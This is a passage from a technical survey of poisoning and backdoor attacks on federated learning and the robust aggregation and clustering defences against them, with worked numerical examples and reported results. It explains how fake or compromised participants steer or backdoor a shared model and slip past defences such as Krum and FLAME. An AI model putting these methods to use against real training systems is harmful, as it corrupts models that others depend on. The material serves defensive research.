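An adversary who can register new participants doesn't have to take over existing ones. Seven fake participants added to the federation of ten would make up 41 percent of the enlarged group, and they need no real data.

Cao and Gong (2022) designed an untargeted attack of this kind, called MPAF. The adversary chooses a model with low accuracy, and in every round the fake participants send updates that pull the shared model towards it. To compute these updates, they need only the current shared model and the chosen one, so they don't need to know what the honest participants are doing.

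The same approach works for a targeted attack if the attackers choose a different destination. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) describes *CollaPois*, an attack in which compromised participants pull the shared model towards one that already contains a backdoor. The shared model then settles in a small region around the backdoored model. The more the honest participants' data differ, the fewer compromised participants the attack needs.

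A common destination also helps the attackers stay consistent from round to round. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) attributes the weakness of many earlier attacks to malicious updates that agree within a round but partly cancel out across rounds. Suppose four attackers together move the model by 0.4 in each of 100 rounds. The model ends up about $0.4\sqrt{100}$, or 4, from its starting point if they choose an unrelated direction every time, but 40 away if they always push the same way. Honest updates would counteract some of this, but the difference is large enough to matter even when a defence weakens each push.

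The attack built on this observation, PoisonedFL, is also untargeted and uses fake participants who know nothing about the genuine ones. It defeated eight defences on five datasets and did more damage than seven earlier attacks. The researchers also designed new defences specifically against it, but could adapt the attack to defeat those too. The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* describes the experiment that motivated the design, in which the number of fake participants was 20 percent of the number of genuine ones, or one sixth of the enlarged federation. Adding that many fakes is easy where anybody can register a device, but a consortium of hospitals would notice new members.

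Fake participants are harder to use for data poisoning because they need data to train on. Earlier Sybil attacks often gave them data from a compromised participant. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes this sharing as burdensome and impractical, and instead generates artificial training data for the fake participants. It uses gradient matching, which searches for examples that change the model in roughly the way the attacker wants. In *SCA*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues show that attackers can also use fake participants for label flipping in networks of industrial devices.

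### What a group can achieve against any defence

Researchers developed and tested all of these attacks against particular ways of combining updates. In *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019) proved a result that holds for any learning procedure with several parties, whatever defence is built into it.

Their adversary carries out a $(k,p)$-poisoning attack, in which it partly controls what $k$ of the $m$ parties send. It must choose the $k$ parties before training starts. Whenever one of them is due to send a message, the adversary can change the probability distribution the message is drawn from, but the new distribution must stay within a total variation distance of $p$ from the honest one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The adversary can change nothing if $p =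 0$ and can make any change if $p = 1$. With $p = 0.1$, it could send an honest message 90% of the time and a message of its choice the other 10%.

Let $B$ be any bad property of the finished model, such as misreading one particular image. Training depends on chance, because the data are random, so without an attack $B$ occurs with some probability $\mu$. The theorem guarantees a $(k,p)$-poisoning attack that raises this probability to

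$$\mu^{\,1 - pk/m} ,$$

minus an error that the adversary can make as small as they like by computing for longer. If $\mu = 0.01$ and the adversary fully controls a fifth of the parties, the new probability is $0.01^{0.8}$, or about 0.025. Four of the ten participants in our example would raise it to 0.063, and half of all parties would raise it to 0.1. Since only the product $pk$ counts, full control over two parties gives the same guarantee as half control over four.

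In the attack behind the theorem, when it is a corrupted party's turn, the adversary draws a message that this party might honestly have sent and simulates the rest of the training with honest messages. If the simulated model has property $B$, the party sends the message. Otherwise, the adversary tries another. An honest party could have sent any of these messages, so they contain no wrong labels unless the honest data do.

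The formula follows from comparing this adversary with one who controls every message. That adversary could make $B$ certain, so every course of training that ends in $B$ would become $1/\mu$ times as likely. An adversary who controls a fraction $q = pk/m$ of the messages makes such a course at least $(1/\mu)^q$ times as likely, on average over the possible choices of $k$ parties. Multiplying $\mu$ by this factor gives $\mu^{1-q}$. Because this is an average, some group of $k$ parties must do at least this well, but not every group will.

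No theorem this general could guarantee the adversary more. Suppose the error occurs only if all ten participants send unusual data, and each does so independently with probability 0.63. Then $\mu$ is $0.63^{10}$, or about 0.01. An adversary who controls two participants can make those two send unusual data, but the other eight must still do so by chance, which has probability $0.63^8$, or about 0.025. The preprint of the paper, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), stated a larger guarantee for errors on a single test example, which would give about 0.208 here. That guarantee cannot hold in general, because this adversary can reach only 0.025.

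The theorem assumes that the adversary can simulate the rest of the training, which requires drawing samples from the data distribution of every party, including the honest ones. The adversary doesn't need to see the honest parties' actual data or individual updates, only their effect on the shared model, so hiding individual updates by secure aggregation would not stop the attack. If the server combines the updates in a partly random way, the adversary must also know the random choices. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend these strong assumptions by comparison with cryptography, where researchers usually assume the adversary has everything that might leak and ask whether the system is still secure.

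The guarantee is also weak when the bad outcome is already very unlikely. If a clean model has a one in a million chance of misclassifying a particular green car as a bird, four corrupted participants out of ten raise that probability only to about one in 4,000. The boosting attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues made this kind of error almost certain against plain averaging. A good defence may rule out boosting, but it can't remove the smaller advantage that the theorem guarantees to an adversary with the required knowledge.

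### Do the attackers have to communicate?

The corrupted parties in this theorem do not need to send each other messages. Each can run its own simulation from what it has seen of the training so far, without knowing which other parties are corrupted. But they need a common aim and the same extensive knowledge of everybody's data.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that real attackers could also work together without communicating, and with far less knowledge. They point out that studies often assume an adversary who controls about 20 percent of participants, which in a federation of a million phones means 200,000 devices. Coordinating them would require something like a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that take orders from a central server. But phones join and leave unpredictably, firewalls may detect the traffic, and the attack fails if somebody shuts down the server.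 An attacker could create fake participants instead of hijacking devices, but a federation can check whether its participants are genuine.

Their alternative is malware that carries the same instructions to every infected device, where each copy works alone. In each round, a copy first trains honestly on the device's own data and then shifts the result in a harmful direction. It bases the shift on how much the shared model changed in past rounds. For every parameter, it takes the median of these changes and adds four times their typical deviation from the median. It treats the results as a vector, whose length sets the size of the shift. The method assumes that, late in training, successive shared models differ by about as much as honest participants' models do. Each attacker can then use past changes to estimate the spread of honest models without pooling information with other attackers.

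Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets, usually with 20 percent of participants malicious. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model for handwritten digits lost. Multi-Krum averages several updates chosen by Krum's method, and FLTrust compares updates with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset.

| Server's rule | XFED | Min-Max | A Little Is Enough | PoisonedFL |
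|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 81.4 | 17.7 | 5.0 | 83.6 |
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 6.9 | 14.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 11.3 | 3.6 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

XFED did at least as well as the attacks that rely on coordination under most of these rules. Its lead was very large under FLAME but small under the median and the trimmed mean, and FLTrust limited the loss from every attack to about 8 points or less. An attack that Fang and colleagues tailored to the trimmed mean did more damage under that rule than XFED, causing a loss of 21.3 points. PoisonedFL performed poorly, which is hard to reconcile with its own paper, where it defeated eight defences. The two studies used different set-ups, so I would not rely much on the ranking of individual attacks.

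XFED's attackers never exchange messages, but they are still coordinated because they all run the same code and receive the same shared model. In the paper's notation, the "update" that each attacker shifts is its full set of parameters after local training, and the more successful version of the attack pushes these parameters towards zero. Since every participant starts the round from the same shared model, the attackers' parameters are similar, so they push in similar directions. The shared model therefore provides much of the alignment that the attackers would otherwise have to arrange.

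The test conditions also favoured attackers who work alone. Five of the six collections were IID by default, so an attacker's own data resembled everyone else's. Most of the experiments simulated cross-silo federations, where Mouri and colleagues consider collusion unrealistic because the adversary would have to breach several well-protected organisations. But XFED would require the same breaches. Once an adversary controlled four of ten companies, making them exchange a few numbers each round would probably be easier than the breaches were.

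XFED is untargeted, so its results do not show that a group can plant a backdoor just as well without communicating. Simple targeted attacks don't require contact during training. In Tolpegin and colleagues' label-flipping attack, the attackers only had to agree to relabel dogs as cats. Malware could likewise assign each device part of a trigger and fix the boost in advance, at 2.5 for an expected four in ten malicious participants. Without communication, though, the attackers can't correct the boost when the server selects more or fewer of them than expected. They also can't pool their clean updates, which matters most when participants' data differ and one attacker's data are a poor guide to everyone else's.

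## Why do differences between honest participants hide an attack?

Differences in data hinder attackers who work alone, but they hinder the server more. If all honest updates were nearly identical, the server could discard any update that stood out. When honest updates differ, an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest participant with unusual data, and a poisoned update may not look unusual at all. Even the simplest robust aggregation rules have this problem.

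### Three replacements for the average

In research on these rules, a Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault. Let $n$ be the number of participants in a round and $f$ the largest number of Byzantine participants the server is meant to withstand.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, introduced Krum, which gives every update $\Delta_i$ the score

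$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. It would be simpler to choose the update closest to all the others, but two attackers can defeat that rule. One sends an update so far away that it shifts the centre of the whole set, and the other sends exactly that centre. Krum prevents this by leaving the most distant updates out of each score. Its guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, so a server with ten participants can plan for three attackers but not for four. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change to the rule that raises the limit to anything below half.

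The other two rules treat each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both. For parameter $k$, the coordinate-wise median is

$$\operatorname{med}\{\Delta_{1,k}, \dots, \Delta_{n,k}\},$$

and the trimmed mean is

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x ,$$

where $U_k$ contains the values that remain after the server removes the largest and the smallest share $\beta$ of them. The median tolerates a share of attackers somewhat below one half. The trimmed mean tolerates a share of up to $\beta$, which must itself be below one half, so the server needs some idea of how many attackers to expect. With ten participants and $\beta = 0.3$, it drops the three lowest and three highest values and averages the four in between.

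These rules can work well when participants' data are alike. Yin and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits at random among 40 machines, two of which relabelled every digit $y$ as $9-y$. With plain averaging, the relabelling reduced accuracy from 88.0 to 76.8 percent, while the median reached 87.2 percent and the trimmed mean 86.9.

Even so, a defence that tolerates attackers can let them reverse the direction of an update. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, -0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones, -4 and -2. The median of all five is -0.1, which is an honest value but moves the model in the opposite direction from the honest average of 0.1. A malicious minority can't push the median outside the range of the honest values, but it can push it a long way within that range. The range widens as honest participants differ more.

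### Losing rare data without an outlier

Suppose eight of ten participants are honest. For one parameter, five of them send 0, and the other three, who have rare data, send 1. The honest average is 0.375. The two attackers also send 0. The plain average falls to 0.3, a modest error, but the median is 0. Krum with $f = 2$ also selects 0, because every 0 has six identical neighbours and a score of 0, while every 1 has a score of 4. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end gives 0.17.

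Neither attacker is an outlier, since each sends exactly what most honest participants send. The failure would occur even without the attackers. With only the eight honest participants, the median would still be 0, and Krum would still choose 0. The three participants with rare data could take part in every round without affecting this parameter.

A rule that ignores honest participants with rare data can also help a targeted attack. When only a few honest participants have photographs of green cars, their updates do the most to undo a green-car backdoor, so ignoring them would help the backdoor survive.

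Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found the same failure in trained models. They first trained on handwritten digits with 20 honest participants and no attackers, making some digits much rarer than others. In a second test, with balanced classes, 5 of 25 participants used what the researchers call the mimic attack, in which all the attackers copy the updates of one honest participant. The table shows the resulting models' accuracy in percent.

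| Rule | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, different data | Mimic attack, similar data | Mimic attack, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, models with an accuracy below 90 percent in the test without attackers had learned only the two or three most common digits. Larger batches don't solve this, because they make each participant's update more precise without making the updates of participants with different data more similar.

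Plain averaging did better than any of the robust rules under the mimic attack, but that is no reason to prefer it, because a single boosted update can control the result. Centred clipping did almost as well and also limits boosting. The server starts from a guess of the average, caps the length of each update's difference from that guess, and averages the capped differences. The right cap depends on how much honest updates vary, which the server doesn't know in advance, and the guarantee covers at most 10 percent attackers. Attackers who stay within the cap can also still push in the same direction, as four of ten did in the earlier example.

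### The error that no rule can remove

Even a cleverer rule could not reliably recover 0.375 in the one-parameter example. Suppose exactly two of the ten participants are known to be attackers, and the server receives seven 0s and three 1s. If both attackers sent 0, the honest average is 3/8 (0.375). If both sent 1, it is 1/8. The server receives the same ten numbers in either case, so any estimate will be off by at least 0.125 in one of them. An estimate of 0.25 minimises the largest possible error.

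Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. It concerns gradients rather than updates. A gradient gives the direction in which a participant's loss rises fastest, and a participant who takes a single training step sends a scaled copy of it with the sign reversed. Let $G^2$ be a bound on the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean. Then for any training method there are problems on which the squared length of the average honest gradient stays at least of order

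$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 .$$

This length would be zero at the best model for the honest participants, so the server can't reach that model in general, however long it trains. Doubling the share of attackers doubles the unavoidable error, and doubling the differences between honest participants quadruples it.

Training can avoid the bound if the model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data perfectly. All honest gradients then shrink to zero as training approaches the best model, so honest participants increasingly agree, and an attacker who keeps pushing the model in another direction stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can then reach the optimum if attackers are rare enough. They consider a perfect fit realistic for modern neural networks, but it is impossible when two honest participants attach different labels to the same input.

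I don't think this exception offers much protection against backdoors. The theorem measures error by the loss on honest participants' data, and a model that handles all that data correctly may still contain a backdoor for inputs that no honest participant holds. Karimireddy and colleagues say they are concerned with overall accuracy.

### How many attackers are too many?

The bound above assumes that one number, $G$, limits the differences between honest participants however well or badly the model currently performs. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that this fails even for ordinary least-squares regression, where the differences can grow without limit as the model moves away from a good fit. They therefore allow the limit to grow too:

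$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert g_i - \bar g \rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \bar g \rVert^2 .$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest participants, $g_i$ is the gradient of participant $i$, and $\bar g$ is the average honest gradient. $G$ accounts for the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where $\bar g$ is zero. $B$ determines how quickly disagreement may grow with the length of $\bar g$.

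*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026), which proves a similar bound for training on random batches, uses an example with two honest participants and one parameter $x$. With slightly different letters, their gradients are

$$\mu x + (bx + c) \quad\text{and}\quad \mu x - (bx + c),$$

so the average is $\mu x$, and the best shared model has $x = 0$. The participants still disagree by $c$ there, which gives $G = c$ if $b$ is zero. If instead $c$ is zero, then $B = b/\mu$. When $B = 1$, one participant's gradient is $2\mu x$ and the other's is always 0. In other words, only one of the two has data with any bearing on this parameter.

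Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2} .$$

For $B = 0$, this gives the familiar limit of one half. For $B = 1$, it gives one third, so a federation of ten participants could withstand at most three attackers.

A simple case makes the formula easier to understand. Suppose a share $p$ of honest participants have data that bear on some parameter, and all of these send the same gradient $g$, while the remaining honest participants send 0. The average is $pg$ and the average squared distance from it is $p(1-p)g^2$, so $B^2 = (1-p)/p$. If we put this into the limit and rearrange, we get

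$$f < p\,(n-f) .$$

The attackers must be fewer than the honest participants with relevant data. Otherwise, they could pose as specialists who want the opposite change, and the server could not tell which group to believe. In the one-parameter example, three honest participants have the rare data, so two attackers meet this condition but three would not. The other five honest participants do not help the server decide, although they make the attackers a small minority of the federation.

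The error also grows quickly as the attackers approach the limit. Allouah and colleagues show that it can't generally be smaller than

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\;G^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ describes how sharply the honest loss curves upwards around its minimum. With three attackers among ten participants, the middle fraction is 0.75 for $B = 0$ and 3 for $B = 1$. With only one attacker it is 0.125 and 0.14, so $B$ hardly matters.

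In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest participants each had images of a single digit class and were joined by one to nine attackers who reversed the sign of their gradients. Training with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or the geometric median failed to converge once attackers exceeded a quarter of all participants. The formula gives a limit of a quarter when $B^2 = 2$, but only a rough estimate of $B$ was available for this task, so the test doesn't confirm the exact limit.

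In *Towards Robust Federated Learning*, Soubih, Lahmer and colleagues (2025) varied both the data and the attackers in a more typical federation, but used no robust rule. They divided microscope images of blood cells among 50 participants by a Dirichlet split with $\alpha$ set to 0.9, 0.3 or 0.1. The server selected 10 percent of participants in each of 100 rounds. To compare the splits under attack, they had 30 percent of participants flip labels at a poison concentration of 0.8. Accuracy fell as the data became more uneven, with the largest drop at $\alpha = 0.1$, and poisoning made the fall steeper.

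They also raised the malicious share from 0 to 50 percent and, separately, the concentration of poison in each malicious participant's data from 0 to 0.8. Raising the share did more damage than raising the concentration. FedNova, a variant of FedAvg meant to correct for participants who take different numbers of training steps, held up better than FedAvg. The paper's explanation is that FedNova stops some participants from having too much influence, but the formula in the paper gives more weight to participants who take more steps, so the reason is unclear.

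The experiment supports, though not very precisely, the claim that uneven data and poisoning make each other worse. Soubih and colleagues show the accuracies only in charts, and the attack was untargeted. In separate runs, they found that uneven data also lower accuracy without any attack, so the comparison needs the clean model at each $\alpha$.

Their set-up also shows how random selection can give attackers a majority in a round even when they are a minority overall. Of the 50 participants, 15 are malicious, and the server picks 5 at random each round. In about 15 percent of rounds, at least three of the five are malicious, so a rule that relies on an honest majority in the round would not help.

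### Mixing updates before combining them

If robust rules fail because honest updates differ too much, the server can first try to make the updates more alike. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of $s$, and averages each group. It then applies a rule such as the median to the group averages. The averaging divides the expected squared differences between the rule's honest inputs by $s$.

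In the one-parameter example with $s = 2$, bucketing groups the seven 0s and three 1s into five pairs and averages each pair. Two thirds of the time, the three 1s land in different pairs and the median of the five averages is 0.5. Otherwise the median is 0. Over many rounds the result averages 0.33, close to the honest average of 0.375, so the participants with rare data have an effect again.

But bucketing lets one attacker spoil a whole group's average. When ten participants are paired at random, three attackers end up in three different pairs two thirds of the time. They then control three of the five averages and can set the median to whatever they like. Without bucketing, the median would withstand four attackers.

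Bucketing with $s = 2$ raised the median's accuracy under the mimic attack from 64.3 to 78.6 percent, and the geometric median's from 78.9 to 91.2 percent. Krum's accuracy rose from 37.3 to only 53.2 percent. The theoretical guarantee for Krum doesn't apply here, because it requires fewer than a quarter of the groups to contain attackers. With 20 percent of participants malicious, up to 40 percent of groups of two can contain an attacker.

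Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, criticise bucketing for its dependence on luck, since an unfavourable shuffle can leave a round unprotected. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest neighbours, counting the update itself:

$$\Delta_i' = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} \Delta_{i:j} ,$$

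where $\Delta_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th closest update to $\Delta_i$. It then applies Krum, the median or another rule to the mixed updates.

In the example, with $f = 2$, each 0 becomes the average of seven 0s and one 1, which is 0.125. Each 1 becomes the average of three 1s and five 0s, which is 0.375. The median of the mixed values is 0.125. This is better than 0, but it is what the right answer would be if two of the three participants with rare data were attackers. Bucketing comes closer to the right answer on average here, but nearest-neighbour mixing gives the same result every time.

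*Fixing by Mixing* bounds each aggregation rule's squared error by a coefficient $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean. With $f$ attackers among $n$ participants, $\kappa$ is at least $f/(n-2f)$, which approaches zero as attackers become rare. The trimmed mean's $\kappa$ also approaches zero, but for Krum and the median it stays near a constant. This is consistent with their failure when participants' data differ, even without attackers. After nearest-neighbour mixing, their coefficients also shrink in proportion to the share of attackers.

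Mixing has drawbacks. The server needs a value for $f$ and has to compare every pair of updates, which secure aggregation would prevent. It also mixes in any poisoned update that lies close to honest ones, as those from attacks such as Min-Max do. Mixing also doesn't remove the limit on the number of attackers, because the four rules that failed in the digit test when more than a quarter of participants were attackers already used nearest-neighbour mixing.

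### Why large models give attackers more room

If honest updates vary by about $\sigma$ in each of $N$ parameters, a typical one lies about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$ from their average, which is $1000\,\sigma$ for a model with a million parameters. An attacker can send the honest average with a single parameter changed by nearly $1000\,\sigma$, and this update will be no further from the average than a typical honest one. Distance alone can't distinguish an update that differs slightly in every parameter from one that differs a lot in a single parameter.

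El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, used this to build an attack that made models useless. A targeted attacker could try to use the same leeway on the few parameters that a backdoor needs. Taking the median of each parameter stops a huge change to a single parameter, but not a small shift in all of them like the one in *A Little Is Enough*.

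El Mhamdi and colleagues responded with Bulyan, which combines both kinds of check. The server applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly until it has selected $n - 2f$ updates. For each parameter, it then averages only the $n - 4f$ selected values closest to their median. This reduces an attacker's leeway in any one parameter from the order of $\sqrt{N}$ to the order of $1/\sqrt{N}$. But Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f + 3$, so a federation of ten participants can guard against only one attacker. It is also likely to drop values from participants with rare data, because it keeps only those closest to the median.

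The guarantees for simpler rules also weaken as models grow. Yin and colleagues' condition for the median can hold only if there are more participants than parameters, which rules out almost any neural network. Krum's guarantee requires honest updates to vary little compared with the length of their average. If three of ten participants are attackers, the typical deviation must be less than about a ninth of that length. If the seven honest updates are perpendicular to one another, the deviation is about two and a half times that length. Blanchard and colleagues suggest reducing the deviation with larger batches, but these reduce only the randomness from the choice of examples, so differences between participants remain.

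Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, report that attackers can shift the result of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median by order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon N}$ in the worst case, where $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of honest updates in any direction, $\varepsilon$ is the share of attackers and $N$ is the number of parameters. The best possible rules reduce this to $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is a thousand times smaller for a million parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives the same comparison for the median and the trimmed mean.

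The coefficients in *Fixing by Mixing* contain no factor of $N$ because they multiply a measure of how much participants differ that already includes it. This measure is the total variance over all parameters, which is $N\sigma^2$ if each parameter has variance $\sigma^2$.

Rules that achieve the smaller shift find the direction in which the updates vary most, then remove or give less weight to updates that lie far out along it. Finding this direction takes a number of steps proportional to $N^3$, or $10^{18}$ for a million parameters. In practice, the server therefore has to split each update into short pieces and apply the rule to each piece separately. Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack that shifts each piece by nearly the maximum amount, and together these shifts restore the factor of $\sqrt{N}$. With 20 percent of updates malicious, the attack in several cases reduced accuracy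 from over 80 percent to below 10 percent, where earlier attacks had reduced it by less than 5 percentage points.

Privacy protection similarly adds error. A server may add random noise to hide each participant's entire contribution, and it must add enough to hide even participants whose data are unusual. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that the resulting error grows with both $G^2$ and the number of parameters, even when every participant is honest.

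## How does clustering separate honest updates from poisoned ones?

Rules such as Krum and the median estimate a single centre for the updates, so they tend to leave out honest participants whose updates are far from it. A clustering defence allows for several centres. The server sorts similar updates into groups, decides which groups to trust, and averages the updates in the trusted groups. Its designers have to choose which parameters to compare, how to measure distance, which algorithm forms the groups, and which groups the server keeps, and a bad choice can do more harm than plain averaging.

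### An example with ten updates

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Five honest participants with common data send updates near (1, 0.1), two honest participants with rare data send updates near (0.2, 1), and three attackers send updates near (0.9, −0.8). The attackers' updates nearly match the common ones on the first parameter, which could help preserve ordinary accuracy, but push the second parameter down. The seven honest updates average to (0.77, 0.36). Without a defence, the attackers shift the average to (0.81, 0.01), cancelling nearly all of the honest change to the second parameter.

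The simplest algorithm for finding groups is k-means. The server chooses a number of clusters, $k$, and places that many centres. It assigns each update to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to make the total squared distance between updates and their centres as small as possible. With $k = 2$, the server has to join two of the three groups in the example:

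| Groups joined | Group left alone | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Common and poisoned | Rare | 1.54 |
| Common and rare | Poisoned | 2.07 |
| Rare and poisoned | Common | 4.48 |

Two-means therefore groups the attackers with the honest majority and isolates the participants with rare data. If the server keeps only the larger cluster, it discards two honest updates and raises the attackers' share from 30 to 37.5 percent. The average of the remaining eight updates is (0.96, −0.24), which is worse than the plain average because the second parameter moves in the attackers' direction.

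With three clusters, k-means separates all the groups. If the server uses only the largest cluster, the result is (1, 0.1). This removes both the attack and the rare data, and the second parameter moves by 0.1 instead of 0.36.

### Which parameters to compare

The outcome changes if the server clusters the updates on one parameter at a time. On the first parameter, two-means again isolates the participants with rare data. On the second, it isolates the attackers, and the server recovers the honest average of 0.36. This is partly luck, since the common group is equally far from both other groups on this parameter and the attackers end up alone only because they outnumber the participants with rare data. A single attacker would join the common group, and the server would reject the rare data again.

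In a large model, comparing updates across all parameters can hide an attack. Suppose honest updates vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of a million parameters, and an attack shifts 100 of them by $5\sigma$. Two honest updates are typically $1414\sigma$ apart, while a poisoned update is typically $1415\sigma$ from an honest one, a difference within chance variation. If the server compares only 1,000 parameters that include the 100 shifted ones, two honest updates are about $45\sigma$ apart and a poisoned update is about $67\sigma$ from an honest one.

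The final layer is a natural place to look for label flipping because it has separate parameters for each class. Tolpegin and colleagues, who measured how well label flipping works, also proposed a defence that uses this layer. According to Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, the server stores some of the final-layer parameters from each round, uses principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which they vary most, and then separates participants into honest and malicious clusters.

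Auror is an early clustering defence from *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016). According to *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018), the server selects the model's most important features and clusters participants' changes to them. It then removes contributions from small clusters that exceed a threshold distance. The defence therefore requires most changes to each selected feature to come from honest participants.

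Shen and colleagues tested Auror on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Without Auror, their attacks succeeded 99 percent of the time when 10 percent of the training data was poisoned. With it, accuracy fell by 3 percent even when 30 percent of participants were malicious. The researchers also claim that an attacker who tries to evade Auror can do only limited damage.

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) describes Auror differently, with the server always forming two clusters and removing the smaller one. The difference matters most when nobody is attacking, because a server that always removes the smaller cluster would discard honest participants in every round. A distance threshold could prevent this.

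*Defending against targeted poisoning attacks in federated learning* (2022) describes a later defence that selects parameters indicative of an attack and reduces them to a few dimensions. The server clusters the results with X-means, a variant of k-means that starts with few clusters and splits one whenever the better fit justifies adding another cluster. The server then trains a clean model on the updates it judges benign.

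In tests on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, this defence found up to 95 percent of malicious updates and classified up to 99 percent of all updates correctly. The 99 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a defence that accepts every update is already 90 percent accurate when a tenth of them are malicious. The same selection and compression also improved Krum and the trimmed mean, so at least part of the benefit comes from choosing the right parameters and not from clustering.

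### Distance and direction

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance depends on both the direction and the length of an update. Many defences use cosine distance instead, which depends only on direction:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert} .$$

Cosine distance is 0 for updates that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. In the example, the common updates are at a cosine distance of 0.32 from the poisoned ones and 0.71 from the rare ones. Cosine distance therefore doesn't solve the problem here, because the attackers' updates are still closer to the majority's than the updates from honest participants with rare data are.

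If the attackers boost their updates to three times the original length, their Euclidean distance from the common group grows from 0.9 to 3.0 and two-means now isolates them correctly, but their cosine distance stays at 0.32. A defence that uses cosine distance can't be misled by the length of an update, but it also can't detect boosting, so it needs a separate limit on length.

The effect of boosting also depends on whether the server compares updates or complete models. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues write that boosting doesn't affect the cosine distances in FLAME, but their published algorithm computes those distances from participants' complete models. Suppose the shared model in the example starts the round at (10, 0). The attackers' models are then near (10.9, −0.8), at an angle of 4.7 degrees from the common ones. Tripling the attackers' updates increases this angle to 11.2 degrees,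 while the angle between the updates themselves stays at 47 degrees.

### Clustering without a fixed number of groups

Agglomerative clustering, a form of hierarchical clustering, starts with each update in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. With average linkage, the distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs of updates with one from each cluster. In the example, the algorithm first merges updates within each group, then joins the common and poisoned groups at a cosine distance of 0.32, and adds the rare group at 1.01. The server gets three clusters if it stops before the merge at 0.32, and the same two clusters as two-means if it stops between 0.32 and 1.01.

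The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes a defence that uses agglomerative hierarchical clustering with cosine distance and average linkage. It notes that one such method, Clipped-Clustering, performs much worse on non-IID data.

DBSCAN finds clusters where updates are dense. The server sets a radius and a minimum number of updates that must lie within it. An update that meets this minimum is a core update. Core updates within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other updates within the radius of a core update. The rest are outliers. If the server uses a cosine radius of 0.1 and a minimum of three updates, counting the update itself, the common and poisoned groups each form a cluster, and the two updates with rare data are outliers. With a radius of 0.4, the common and poisoned groups merge.

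HDBSCAN removes the need to choose a radius. It examines how clusters break up as the radius shrinks and keeps those that last over a wide range of radii, so different clusters can have different densities. The server still has to set a minimum cluster size. A small minimum lets a few attackers form a cluster, while a large one causes small groups of honest participants to be labelled outliers.

### Which cluster to trust

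None of these algorithms identifies the honest cluster. In the example, the server could find all three groups and still not know whether the group near (0.9, −0.8) consists of attackers or of hospitals with unusual patients.

The usual method is to trust the largest cluster, on the assumption that most participants are honest. This can fail when honest participants split into several groups. If the five common participants in the example divided into groups of two and three with different data, the three attackers would match the largest honest group in size. Keeping smaller clusters as well doesn't help, because any minimum cluster size low enough to include the two participants with rare data also includes the three attackers.

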